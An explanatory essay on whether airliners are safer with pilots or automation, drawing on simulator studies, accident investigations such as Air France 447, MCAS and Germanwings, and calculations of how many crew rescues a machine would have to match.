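Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. In the simulator, they flew with the autopilot on, then by hand with the flight director's steering cues, then by hand with only the basic instruments.

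The 16 pilots' hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. During the arrival, they strayed more than 300 feet from 1 of 48 assigned altitudes with the autopilot on, and from 5 of 48 in each of the two conditions without it. This difference could be due to chance. Only two of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying by hand. The researchers took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, a skill they had all learned but none had practised recently. Fifteen of the 16 made at least one significant error. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in judging where to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum height. Nearly all could still operate the equipment, but many lost track of where they were or what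 came next. Casner told Inside Science that keeping track of this is "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also secretly disabled the system that would have alerted the pilots to instrument failures, then made instruments fail. When one altimeter gave a false reading, five pilots never looked at another one, and all five left their assigned height. When every airspeed reading was false, all 16 pilots said something was wrong and 15 worked out what it was. But 15 of the 16 had already followed the false reading until the stall warning went off. (An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose much of their lift.) Half the pilots set off the warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times.

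About every two minutes, except during the instrument failures, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time with the autopilot on and 7 per cent when they flew by hand using only the instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more also set off more stall warnings, with a correlation of 0.76. Inattention may have weakened their skills, or weaker pilots may daydream more. Sixteen volunteers are too few to tell which explanation is right, and the study had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation. But its results match those of a 1971 experiment, in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight.

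In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients afterwards. If the AI caused the whole fall, it reduced experienced doctors' unaided detection rate by about a fifth within months. But the researchers compared two periods and did not assign doctors to AI at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

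### Air France 447

The airspeed failure in the NASA simulator had already happened to an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by the BEA, France's accident investigators, the accident began when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

At about 2.00 universal time, three and a half hours after take-off, the captain left the cockpit to rest. The aircraft was at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with 228 people on board. The less experienced of the two co-pilots at the controls was flying. In the previous 30 days that pilot had logged 61 hours in the air but only one landing. At about 2.08 the crew turned slightly left, then slowed a little for turbulence.

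At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. The aircraft began to roll right. The pilot flying corrected the roll but also pulled the nose up, and a stall warning sounded briefly twice. Because the speed readings were unreliable, the flight computers had also switched off the protections that normally prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft.

Eleven seconds later the other co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds. The nose rose to 11 degrees and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, which slowed it down. The other co-pilot told his colleague several times to descend. The pilot flying lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. By 2:10:36 the left-hand display showed the correct speed again, after 29 seconds of wrong readings.

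At 2:10:51 the stall warning started again, and this time continued for 54 seconds. The pilot flying applied full thrust and pulled the nose up, when he needed to push it down. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. At 2:11:37 the other co-pilot took control, but the pilot flying took it back almost immediately without saying so.

The captain returned about five seconds later. The aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute, and its wings were meeting the air at an angle of more than 40 degrees. The measured speeds then became so low that the computers rejected them, and the stall warning stopped. After 2.12 the pilot flying sometimes pushed the nose down, as he should have, but this made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice he responded by pulling up, which silenced it.

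At about 2:13:45 both co-pilots were moving their controls at the same time. The ground warning sounded at 2:14:17, and the recording ended 11 seconds later, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected. Everyone on board died. The crew had never mentioned the continuous stall warning.

BEA found several reasons why the crew didn't understand the situation. The aircraft displayed many fault messages, but none identified the airspeed as the cause. A separate alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have masked the stall warning. The flight director's bars disappeared and then came back in a mode that called for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. BEA thinks the pilot flying may have followed them, partly because their return made them seem reliable. If so, automation bias helped to keep the nose up when the stall warning meant he should lower it.

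The co-pilots in this accident had never learned some of the skills they needed, although people often cite it as a case of lost skill. Airline crews did not fly by hand at high altitude. The co-pilots had done their stall training at low altitude, and had known the warning was coming. They were the later generation that Bainbridge worried about, with little experience of older aircraft.

Other crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise before. They too tended to doubt the stall warning, and in the cases BEA studied they never carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed, but none strayed far from their flight path. We therefore can't estimate how often pilots mishandle this kind of handover from one crew's failure, or from the simulator study, in which the co-pilot was a confederate instructed not to point out problems.

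### What training and cockpit design have achieved

Both co-pilots on Air France 447 had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. The exercise showed them inconsistent speeds without any fault messages, so it looked quite different from the real failure, and they never called for the procedure they had practised. In the study by Casner and colleagues, pilots who said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others. The researchers suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

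Since 2019 the FAA has required American airline pilots to practise full stalls and hand-flying with unreliable airspeed in simulators. Those were two of the gaps in the Air France crew's training. Preparing pilots for surprise is harder, because in a simulator they usually know roughly what kind of failure to expect. Bainbridge pointed out that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, and recommended teaching general strategies, with practice on events that only the trainer knows about.

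Practice during ordinary flights may also exercise the wrong skills. In Casner and colleagues' survey, 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes switched off the autopilot and followed the flight director by hand. This gives them practice at handling the controls, but they still rely on the flight director for guidance on what to do. Casner and colleagues recommend flying without it more often and practising navigation and diagnosis more. They also suggest that pilots follow the automation's work more actively, although they doubt that people can improve much at monitoring a system that seldom fails.

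Engineers replaced some models of probe after icing incidents, which makes that failure less likely but does not make crews better at handling it. BEA wanted more attention paid to the handover. It questioned whether the flight director should return automatically, and thought that showing pilots the aircraft's remaining energy and the angle at which the wings meet the air would help them make sense of a stall warning.

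Good displays ought to help a supervisor who has lost track of what the automation is doing. Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that the type of display changed their results, but they had too few experiments to rule out an effect. Accidents like Air France 447 are too rare for accident rates to show much about whether the new training works. Researchers could find out sooner by repeating the NASA test with pilots who have had the training and pilots who haven't.

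### Removing the supervisor or giving them real work

Some people argue that aircraft might be safer without pilots, because people handle emergencies badly and can't stay alert. This assumes that the automation can deal with the situations in which it now hands control back to the pilots. On Air France 447, removing the pilots and changing nothing else would have left an aircraft with no autopilot and nobody to fly it. BEA says that the remaining control system would have held the aircraft nearly level by itself, but turbulence was making it roll, and the thrust was too low to maintain its speed.

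An aircraft without pilots would therefore need a program that kept the wings level and set a suitable pitch and thrust until the speed readings returned. Engineers could write one for this failure because they know about it and the pitch and roll sensors still worked, but they can't do the same for failures they haven't thought of. If crews mishandle 5 per cent of unexpected handovers, as in the invented example, a machine on its own would have to deal successfully with more than 95 per cent of those situations to do better than them. So even out-of-practice pilots may be hard to improve on, unless they also cause many accidents on flights that the machine would have completed safely.

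The opposite conclusion is that pilots should do more of the flying, so that they stay alert and keep their skills. Casner and colleagues' finding that pilots' minds wandered less when they flew by hand supports this view. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) supports it more generally, arguing that engineers treat the variability of human performance as a liability, when few of their own procedures, designs and automated systems would work without it. But variability also includes the Air France co-pilot pulling the nose up, so its value depends on how often improvisation helps.

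Giving pilots more work is also worthwhile only if the benefit in rare emergencies outweighs any extra errors on ordinary flights. Onnasch and colleagues found that routine performance was generally better with more automation, so it would probably get worse if pilots did more themselves. The work must also exercise the skills that fade. An hour of steering by hand wouldn't do much for a pilot's ability to navigate or diagnose a fault, but planning a descent without the computer would be useful practice even with the autopilot steering.

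Bainbridge's own recommendation depends on how fast a failure develops. If people have only a few seconds, she says, the response must be automatic whatever it costs, and if engineers can't provide one and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the system. With slower failures, well-practised people can use a few memorised actions to gain time to think. Her recommendation seems a better guide than either general conclusion. An airliner that loses its speed readings should keep itself steady for several minutes, and its pilots should do enough of the navigation and planning to know what is going on when they take over.

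The case for extended minimum crew operations depends heavily on those minutes, because the second pilot would be resting. The Air France captain came back about 50 seconds after his colleagues first called him. BEA thought he would have found it very difficult to diagnose the problem, because he hadn't seen how it began and there was no time to ask.

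## What accident records say about pilots and automation

Air France 447 is in the accident records because its crew lost the aircraft. Other crews had earlier lost their airspeed readings and landed safely, but we know about them mainly because investigators looked for them after the crash. This imbalance makes it hard to test the fourth premise, that the machine is better across the whole job, including in rare events. To test it by counting, we would need to know how many accidents pilots cause, how many they prevent, and how a machine would have done on the same flights. We can estimate the first fairly well from accident records, but they contain very little information about the other two.

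### Where the 80 per cent comes from

People blamed pilots for accidents and proposed replacing them with machines long before airliners had computers. *The Man in the Machine* (Schultz and Clark, 2020) describes how Hap Arnold, who later commanded the US Army Air Forces, grew angry in 1937 at reports of accidents caused by carelessness and pilot error. He wanted to give the human flyer a smaller role and the "mechanical pilot" a larger one. That same year an army captain, George Holloman, took off, let go of the controls and did not touch them again until the aircraft had landed.

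Uber made much the same argument for air taxis in a 2016 plan, which described pilot error as a leading cause of deaths and concluded that operators would want full autonomy "as quickly as possible". Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) quote the plan in a NASA report, *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, and object that this reasoning assumes pilots make flying less safe overall.

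The statistic behind such arguments is that human error plays a part in 70 to 80 per cent of accidents. *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error* (Holbrook and Null, 2023) gives two sources for the 80 per cent figure. One is a magazine article from 2000 about the US Navy's efforts to reduce crew error. The other, which is the best-known source, is Wiegmann and Shappell's *A Human Error Approach to Aviation Accident Analysis* (2003). It attributes the range to "estimates in the literature" and cites a 1996 paper by the same two researchers, which appears to be their study of US naval accidents between 1977 and 1992. So the figure people now quote about airliners comes partly from military flying.

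Airline figures are similar, but they measure different things. In the early 1990s the Flight Safety Foundation reported that investigators had named the flight crew as the primary cause of 70 to 77 per cent of accidents that destroyed an airliner. Boeing's figure for human error, reproduced in SmartCockpit's *The Role Of Human Factors In Improving Safety*, is over 70 per cent, but it includes errors by mechanics and air traffic controllers. Wiegmann and Shappell count accidents attributable to human error "at least in part". Hazel Courteney, a safety analyst quoted by FlightGlobal, found crew-related issues in 75 per cent of fatal accidents but warned that this did not mean the pilot was at fault. Removing pilots might not prevent all of these accidents, because aircraft would still need mechanics and an accident to which a pilot contributed might have happened anyway.

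The percentage of accidents due to crews also doesn't measure how often crews cause accidents. Suppose an airline industry has ten accidents per million flights, seven of them due to crews, and thirty years later has two per million, 1.4 of them due to crews. The crews' share is 70 per cent both times, although crews now cause a fifth as many accidents per flight. Something like this seems to have happened. The Flight Safety Foundation says the crews' share stayed fairly constant for three decades while aircraft and accident rates improved a great deal, so the rate of accidents due to crews must have fallen about as fast as the rate of other accidents.

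Some of that improvement came from equipment that helped pilots fly. Schultz describes how pilots who flew into cloud used to think their instruments were malfunctioning, and then spiralled into the ground. In 1926 a flight surgeon, David Myers, and an experienced pilot, William Ocker, used a spinning chair to show that anybody loses their sense of direction when they can't see out. Those crashes would count as pilot error, but the remedy was to teach pilots to trust their instruments.

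Kaliardos adds that in many accidents the crew struggled to understand the situation, for instance to work out which automated system had failed. Air France 447 belongs in this group. An investigator can fairly count it as human error, but the probes would also have been blocked on an aircraft without pilots.

### Counting what crews prevent

Holbrook and colleagues compare aviation's safety data with a problem from the Second World War. A military team plotted the bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from missions and assumed that the places with the most holes needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald pointed out that the armour should go where there were no holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. Accident investigators have the opposite sample, since they examine the flights that failed and almost nobody studies the millions that succeeded.

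Holbrook (2021), in *How Safety Thinking Impacts Safety Learning*, tried to show how much accident records might leave out. He took the world's 244 million jet flights from 2007 to 2016, which had 388 accidents. He attributed 80 per cent of the accidents to human error, the top of the usual range, and assumed that pilots intervened to manage an aircraft malfunction on 20 per cent of normal flights. A working group on cockpit automation published the 20 per cent figure in 2013, using observations of crews at work.

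| | Accident | No accident |
|---|---|---|
| Human action identified | 310 | 48,799,922 |
| No human action identified | 78 | 195,199,690 |

Dividing the larger number in the first row by the smaller gives more than 157,000 interventions for each accident involving human error. NASA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) repeats the figure and calls the calculation a "thought exercise". The article appeared in the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, on the same page as an appeal against flying with fewer pilots.

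The figure is a useful reminder of what accident statistics leave out, but it doesn't mean that pilots save 157,000 flights for each one they lose. Holbrook multiplied two percentages and did not count rescues. An intervention may just be switching off a faulty component and using its back-up. A machine could have done the same on many of the 48.8 million flights, and on others the malfunction would have been harmless even if ignored. The comparison also includes every malfunction that crews handled but only the errors that ended in an accident, which leaves out the many smaller errors that crews make and mostly catch.

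However, the 20 per cent covers only aircraft malfunctions. It leaves out storms, other traffic and controllers' mistakes, so it doesn't count cases where a crew avoids a collision in fog.

One of Holbrook's examples is an unremarkable intervention. An airliner was descending towards an airport while its crew discussed a possible change of runway. It went below 24,000 feet when it shouldn't have, and it did not respond when the crew used the autopilot's control panel. They stopped the descent 400 feet lower and landed without further trouble. The pilot described such deviations as a daily occurrence on that route. Holbrook credits the crew with preparing for the change and setting priorities, but notes that they were distracted. Without a crew, the aircraft might have met another one below or continued down harmlessly.

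Flight recordings could help researchers get closer to a real count of how often pilots interrupt a series of events that usually ends badly. NASA took 1,000 flights, half of which were flying too fast at 1,000 feet, and used an algorithm to find what usually came before the excess speed. NASA then looked for the same signs on flights that had reached 1,000 feet at a normal speed. On one flight with these signs, the pilot had selected a new speed in time, and on another the pilot had slowed the descent. Flying too fast at 1,000 feet is much less serious than a crash. The same method could be applied to more dangerous events, though it would not show whether a machine would have intervened too.

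A machine would also have to handle flights that don't go to plan. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study of more than 10 million arrivals at 32 American airports, in which only 12.4 per cent fully followed the published path and heights. The researchers didn't establish why. Some crews may have been avoiding storms, and controllers may have given others a shortcut.

*The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023), a study for the FAA, analysed 14 accidents in which the crew had prevented the worst outcome. It found that pilots had recognised when a standard procedure needed changing, and had worked out solutions to new problems by trial and error. The researchers expect airliners to need pilots for the foreseeable future, because of hidden faults in hardware and software, failures that nobody anticipated, and systems so interconnected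 that one fault sets off dozens of alarms. The study is good evidence of what pilots can do, but it can't show how often they do it, because the researchers chose accidents in which the crew had done well. The 80 per cent figure has a similar limitation, because it is based on flights that ended badly.

### How many rescues a machine would have to match

Some invented figures show why the number of rescues matters. Suppose pilots cause 0.15 accidents per million flights and save 5 flights per million that would otherwise have crashed. Removing the pilots would prevent the 0.15 accidents, but any of the 5 flights that the machine couldn't save would crash. The machine would have to save more than 97 per cent of them to reduce accidents overall, because losing 3 per cent would add 0.15 accidents per million flights and cancel out the gain.

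The machine will also cause some accidents of its own. Let c be the accidents that pilots cause per million flights, r the flights they rescue, m the share of those rescues that the machine can also make, and a the new accidents that the machine causes. Removing the pilots reduces accidents only if

r × (1 − m) + a < c

which rearranges to

m > 1 − (c − a) / r

If the machine causes 0.05 accidents per million flights, it must make more than 98 per cent of the rescues to be an improvement. If it causes 0.15 or more, it would be no improvement even if it made every rescue.

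Nobody knows r, and its possible range is wide. If crews handle a malfunction on 20 per cent of flights, as NASA estimates, they handle 200,000 per million flights. The number of rescues depends on how many of those malfunctions would otherwise have become accidents. In the table, pilots still cause 0.15 accidents per million flights and the machine causes none.

| Share of handled malfunctions that would have ended in an accident | Rescues per million flights | Share of rescues the machine must handle |
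|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 25% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 | 85% |
| 1 in 40,000 | 5 | 97% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 50 | 99.7% |

NASA's figures are compatible with all four rows, from the first, where a rather mediocre machine would be safer than pilots, to the last, where almost no machine would be.

The answer depends just as much on c. Holbrook's 310 accidents come to 1.27 per million flights, far more than 0.15, because they include many in which nobody died. With 1.27 accidents and five rescues, the machine would need to handle only 75 per cent. But a count that includes minor accidents must also include the minor accidents that crews prevent, which would raise the number of rescues.

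Another adjustment favours automation. Crews sometimes correct their own mistakes, as when one pilot notices that the other has entered the wrong altitude. An aircraft without pilots wouldn't need those rescues, so r should include only flights that crews saved from problems they didn't cause.

Some of the remaining rescues would be harder to automate than others. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, and the crew landed safely. Ambrosi, the pilots' union president, says that took two pilots. But a sudden loss of cabin pressure is a known emergency with a standard response, so engineers could program a machine to descend and land. In his other example, the FedEx crew who avoided a Southwest jet at Austin had to realise, in fog, that it was on the runway ahead of them. An automatic landing system follows radio beams and can't detect a jet on the runway.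 A machine would need another sensor, or would have to understand what the controller was telling the other crew.

### Automation that saved aircraft

Accident records leave out crashes that automation prevented, as well as those that pilots prevented. The clearest examples come from the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. The system uses GPS and a stored terrain map to compare the aircraft's projected path with the ground ahead, according to AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that developed it with Lockheed Martin. It starts a recovery only at the last instant. Once the aircraft is at a safe height, it returns control to the pilot, as Asia Times explains. It works even if the pilot is unconscious, but a conscious pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog.

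In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command, the Air Force's fighter headquarters. Even a record that good can't rule out a failure rate of about one in 560 by the usual statistical standard. By 2016 the Air Force had installed the system on more than 600 F-16s, and it had saved four pilots, including a student from an Arizona squadron who had blacked out under high g-forces. Lockheed Martin later put the total saved at ten pilots and nine aircraft.

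In AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*, a NASA project manager recalls that fighter pilots once resisted the technology. They had some reason to, since a system that pulled up too early could ruin a low-level attack or startle a pilot who was in full control. Waiting until the last instant to pull up largely solves this problem. By then, hardly any pilot who is awake and aware of the ground would still be flying towards it, so the system seldom overrides a good decision.

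These saves show that a machine should sometimes be able to overrule a pilot, but not that it could replace one, because the system makes a single decision and leaves the rest of the flight to the pilot. Airline pilots don't manoeuvre hard enough to black out, but some confused crews have flown airliners into mountains, and a similar system might have prevented some of those accidents.

Autoland, a Garmin system for small aircraft, takes over and completes the flight when a passenger presses a button or when it detects that the pilot may be unable to fly. It chooses an airport by comparing factors such as weather, fuel and runway length, uses a synthetic voice to tell air traffic control what it is doing, lands, and stops the engines.

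Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in a twin-engined Beechcraft King Air that had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. The cabin lost pressure, the pilots put on oxygen masks, and Autoland engaged by itself, as its designers intended. According to the aircraft's operator, the pilots were fit to fly but left the system on because they were over mountains in icing conditions and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. Autoland landed the aircraft safely at an airport near Denver.

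This is better evidence for flight without pilots than any number of ordinary automatic landings, because the system decided where to go as well as how to touch down. But the pilots were monitoring it throughout and could have taken over. The system also sent controllers a false message that the pilot was incapacitated, which did no harm in this case. Controllers respond to such a message by clearing other aircraft out of the way, and they couldn't do that for every arrival at a busy airport. One success is also a very small sample, since a system that worked only half the time would have had an even chance of the same record.

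### Automation that endangered aircraft

In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 another 737 MAX, flown by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed near Addis Ababa, killing 157. Both aircraft had a program called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed.

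A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the day before, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the motor that MCAS was using to move the tail, and flew on to Jakarta by hand. The Ethiopian crew also switched it off, but by then they were flying so fast that they could hardly move the tail by hand, and they seem to have switched the motor back on.

Crews therefore saved one of the three flights. That's a poor result, but the same software without a crew would probably have lost all three. This doesn't show that full automation would be worse, because Boeing's safety analysis relied on pilots to recognise the problem within seconds and correct it. Engineers designing an aircraft without pilots could not make that assumption, and a regulator would be unlikely to let them rely so heavily on one sensor. After the crashes, Boeing changed MCAS to compare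 both sensors and to act only once each time it is triggered.

The crashes show what can happen when designers rely on crews to rescue an aircraft without checking whether the crews can do it. The label "human error" also explains little about them. Indonesia's investigators listed the crew's handling of the emergency among the causes, along with the design, the certification and the maintenance of the sensor. People were responsible for all of these, and removing the pilots would eliminate only the first.

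Qantas flight 72 was a purer case of a software fault. On 7 October 2008 the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending bursts of false readings. The flight control computers were supposed to filter these out, but Australia's accident investigators found that the filter could fail if two bursts came 1.2 seconds apart. When that happened, the computers reacted as if the aircraft were about to stall and pushed the nose down so sharply that people and loose objects hit the ceiling. A smaller dive followed a few minutes later. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured.

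The captain pulled back on his stick during the first dive, but at first it had no effect. The crew then faced a stream of false warnings, some for flying too slowly and others for flying too fast. They judged they couldn't trust the automation and landed by hand at Learmonth, on the coast of Western Australia. Sarter and colleagues include the flight among their 14 accidents, and list unexpected behaviour caused by hidden software faults as a problem that will still need people to handle it.

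This dive is a strong example of a crew ignoring information that a machine would have acted on, but weaker evidence that a machine would have crashed the aircraft, because the computers' commands stopped when the false readings did and the autopilot might have held the aircraft level in between. The investigators knew of no other such dive in over 28 million hours of flight by A330s and the related A340. A fault that rare would have escaped any realistic programme of test flights, but it also adds very little to the average accident rate.

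### One fault in thousands of aircraft

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down and lost height. The crew diverted to Tampa, where about 15 people went to hospital. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a computer that moves the control surfaces, and that a recent software version had made the computer vulnerable. On 28 November it told airlines to fix about 6,000 aircraft, more than half of the A320 family then in service, and regulators barred those aircraft from carrying passengers until the work was done.

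The JetBlue pilots don't seem to have rescued the aircraft. Airbus and EASA said the autopilot stayed on throughout and the loss of height was brief. The recall matters more because it showed that a fault in a program, unlike one pilot's bad habit, is present in every aircraft that runs it. An outside event such as a solar storm could set off the fault in many of them on the same day.

Shared faults also make accident records misleading. In another invented example, with 30 million flights a year, pilots cause an average of three fatal accidents a year. A machine causes none in most years, but each year there is a 2 per cent chance that a shared fault destroys 150 aircraft before anyone can ground the fleet. The machine also averages three accidents a year (2 per cent of 150), yet it has a two in three chance of going twenty years without one. If it did, a regulator comparing the two records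 would see about sixty accidents against none, and might reasonably but wrongly conclude that the machine was safer.

Back-up computers don't help much if they share the same fault. Suppose each of three computers fails on one flight in 1,000. If the failures are independent, all three fail together on one flight in a billion. If one failure in 100 comes from a fault they share, all three fail together on about one flight in 100,000. Manufacturers therefore often have separate teams write different software for different computers. Those teams may still work from the same mistaken specification, such as one that doesn't allow for two bursts of false data 1.2 seconds apart.

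Pilots also share faults, since they learn from the same manuals and practise the same exercises. Nearly all the pilots in Casner's simulator followed the same false airspeed reading. But pilots vary more than copies of a program do. The inconsistency that made psychologists less accurate than their own equations also meant that one of the three crews who met the MAX's fault found a way to counter it.

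Once somebody has found a fault in software, it can be corrected quickly across a whole fleet. Most of the A320s needed only an earlier version of the program, which took a few hours to load, and by 1 December fewer than 100 aircraft were still waiting, according to Airbus. By contrast, the FAA's requirement for pilots to practise full stalls took effect ten years after Air France 447. Over many years a fleet of machines could therefore improve faster than a population of pilots, provided that its faults are discovered through incidents like the sudden dive over Florida, before they cause many crashes.

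### When the pilot is the danger

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, an Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, waited for the captain to leave the cockpit and then locked the door. He set the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The captain could not get back in because the door was designed to keep out hijackers. The aircraft flew into the French Alps about ten minutes later, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, concluded that the co-pilot had crashed the aircraft deliberately.

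Deliberate crashes are rare. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, suicides made up under 0.3 per cent of 2,758 fatal civil accidents in the United States over ten years, which is eight at most, and none was on an airline flight. Worldwide, pilots deliberately crashed at least two airliners in the decade that Holbrook studied. One was the Germanwings flight, and the other was a LAM Mozambique flight in 2013, whose captain, investigators found, had done much the same as the Germanwings co-pilot. Two in 244 million flights is about one in 122 million. But as other accidents become rarer, deliberate crashes make up a larger part of the remaining risk, and better training or instruments won't reduce them.

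Deliberate crashes by pilots are the simplest case for removing pilots, because removing them would prevent such crashes. A smaller change might have prevented the Germanwings crash. The co-pilot set the autopilot to fly into a mountain, and the system that detects nearby terrain could only sound a warning. A system like the F-16's could have pulled the aircraft up, but only if the co-pilot couldn't override it the way a fighter pilot can.

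The MAX illustrates the danger of an override that the pilot can't cancel. If such a system received false data, the crew could do nothing about it. If it prevented only deliberate crashes, it would have to cause fewer than one fatal accident per 122 million flights to be worth having. It would also prevent some accidental crashes into terrain, so the actual requirement would be less strict, though still demanding.

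In a second case, on 30 September 2026, the co-pilot of a flydubai Boeing 737 flying from Dubai to Tel Aviv allegedly attacked the captain, Smit Machchhar, with the cockpit's emergency axe and put the aircraft into a steep dive. The aircraft lost more than 16,000 feet in little over half a minute, according to Origo's *A Flydubai másodpilótája baltával támadt a kapitányra* (2026). The Attorney-General of the United Arab Emirates says the co-pilot planned to crash into the terminal at Tel Aviv's airport, but prosecutors' claims about the case have not yet been tested in court.

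The accounts differ on how help reached the cockpit. The captain says he managed to open the door from inside. Gulf News' *flydubai incident* reports the Attorney-General's version, in which a pilot travelling on board noticed the door repeatedly opening and closing and used the access code to get in. Passengers and crew restrained the co-pilot, and two other flydubai pilots landed the aircraft at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia. UA.News' *Flydubai captain recounts cockpit attack by co-pilot* reports that all 172 people on board survived. The captain had noticed nothing suspicious beforehand.

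If the allegations are true, a pilot nearly killed everyone on board, and several people, three of them pilots, prevented it. An aircraft without pilots would not have needed rescuing from this attack, but it could still be open to others. Ambrosi warns that autonomous systems could be hacked, and an attacker who got into software shared by a whole fleet might reach many aircraft at once. There is no record from which to estimate how often that would happen.

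Neither case supports going from two pilots to one. A lone pilot who wanted to crash would have no colleague there to intervene, and would not have to wait for one to leave. Extended minimum crew operations would recreate the Germanwings situation for hours at a time, with one pilot behind a locked door while the other rests. That risk would have to be weighed against the savings, unless the resting pilot could always get back in or a machine could stop the dive.

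The flydubai passengers were also lucky that four pilots were on board. Pandey reports in *flydubai co-pilot was ‘religious extremist’, ‘refused to shake hands with women’* that the airline had sent four because airspace closures in the region might have made the trip too long for one crew's permitted hours. With the usual two, one pilot would have been badly injured and the other restrained, and perhaps nobody on board could have landed the aircraft. An emergency landing system that the cabin crew could switch on would be most useful in that situation, and an airline could install one without removing any pilots from the cockpit.

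## Emergencies that nobody planned for

Engine failures are rare, but designers expect them. Manufacturers write a procedure, airline pilots practise it in simulators, and a program could carry out the same steps. The fourth premise, that the machine is better across the whole job, is harder to defend for emergencies that nobody planned for. Sometimes several known faults occur together, or a known fault occurs in circumstances nobody foresaw, and the crew must work out which procedures still apply. Occasionally no procedure applies, and the crew must find out by experiment what the aircraft can still do.

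Once investigators have explained an accident, engineers can plan for the next one like it. The number of unforeseen emergencies therefore keeps shrinking, although each one may destroy an aircraft before engineers can plan for it.

### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009 an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board hit a flock of Canada geese about two minutes after taking off from LaGuardia in New York. It came down in the Hudson River three and a half minutes later, and everyone survived. The times in the table come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010).

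| Seconds after the strike | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 | The captain notices both engines slowing down |
| 10 | He starts the auxiliary power unit, a small extra engine that supplies electricity |
| 12 | He takes over the controls from the first officer |
| 17 | He asks for the checklist for losing both engines |
| 22 | He reports the emergency and says they are turning back towards LaGuardia |
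| 39 | The first officer starts the checklist |
| 54 | The controller offers runway 13 at LaGuardia, and the captain replies that they can't reach it and may end up in the river |
| 137 | Having also ruled out Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, the captain says they will be in the Hudson |
| 212 | The aircraft hits the water |

The crew knew almost at once that both engines had lost most of their thrust. They did not know how badly the birds had damaged the engines, so the first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them.

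Airbus had written the checklist for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet, because its aircraft spend most of their time at high altitude and a failure was most likely there. It had not considered writing one for low altitude. That approach is sensible for a rule meant to do well on average, but this crew were at about 3,000 feet. The checklist was three pages long and specified a speed of 300 knots to restart the engines, while the aircraft never exceeded 214 knots after the strike. The crew got through about a third of it and never reached the part about landing on water. The airline's training had a similar gap, because pilots practised the failure at 25,000 feet and at least one engine always restarted.

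The captain's most useful departure from the checklist was to start the auxiliary power unit immediately. This was the eleventh step on the list, which the crew never reached. The NTSB credits his decision with maintaining the electrical supply and the computers' stall protection. A program that followed the list in order would have reached that step only after two half-minute waits.

### Could the aircraft have returned to LaGuardia?

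In April 2009 pilots flew the same emergency for the investigators in Airbus simulators in Toulouse. They knew what was coming and turned towards an airport immediately. They landed safely in 8 of 15 usable runs, including 5 of 7 attempts at runway 13. In one run the pilot waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand the failure and decide what to do, and did not make it back to the airport.

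One run proves little, but the geometry supports the same conclusion. Paul, Hole and colleagues (2017) calculate in *Flight Trajectory Planning for Fixed-Wing Aircraft in Loss of Thrust Emergencies* that a gliding A320 travels 17.25 feet forward for each foot of height it loses. In a turn banked at 30 degrees, it travels only 14.9 feet, and the turn's radius is 7,766 feet. A half-turn is therefore about 24,400 feet long and uses about 1,640 feet of height, more than half of flight 1549's maximum height of 3,060 feet. At 200 knots, a 35-second delay can also take an aircraft nearly two nautical miles further from the runway.

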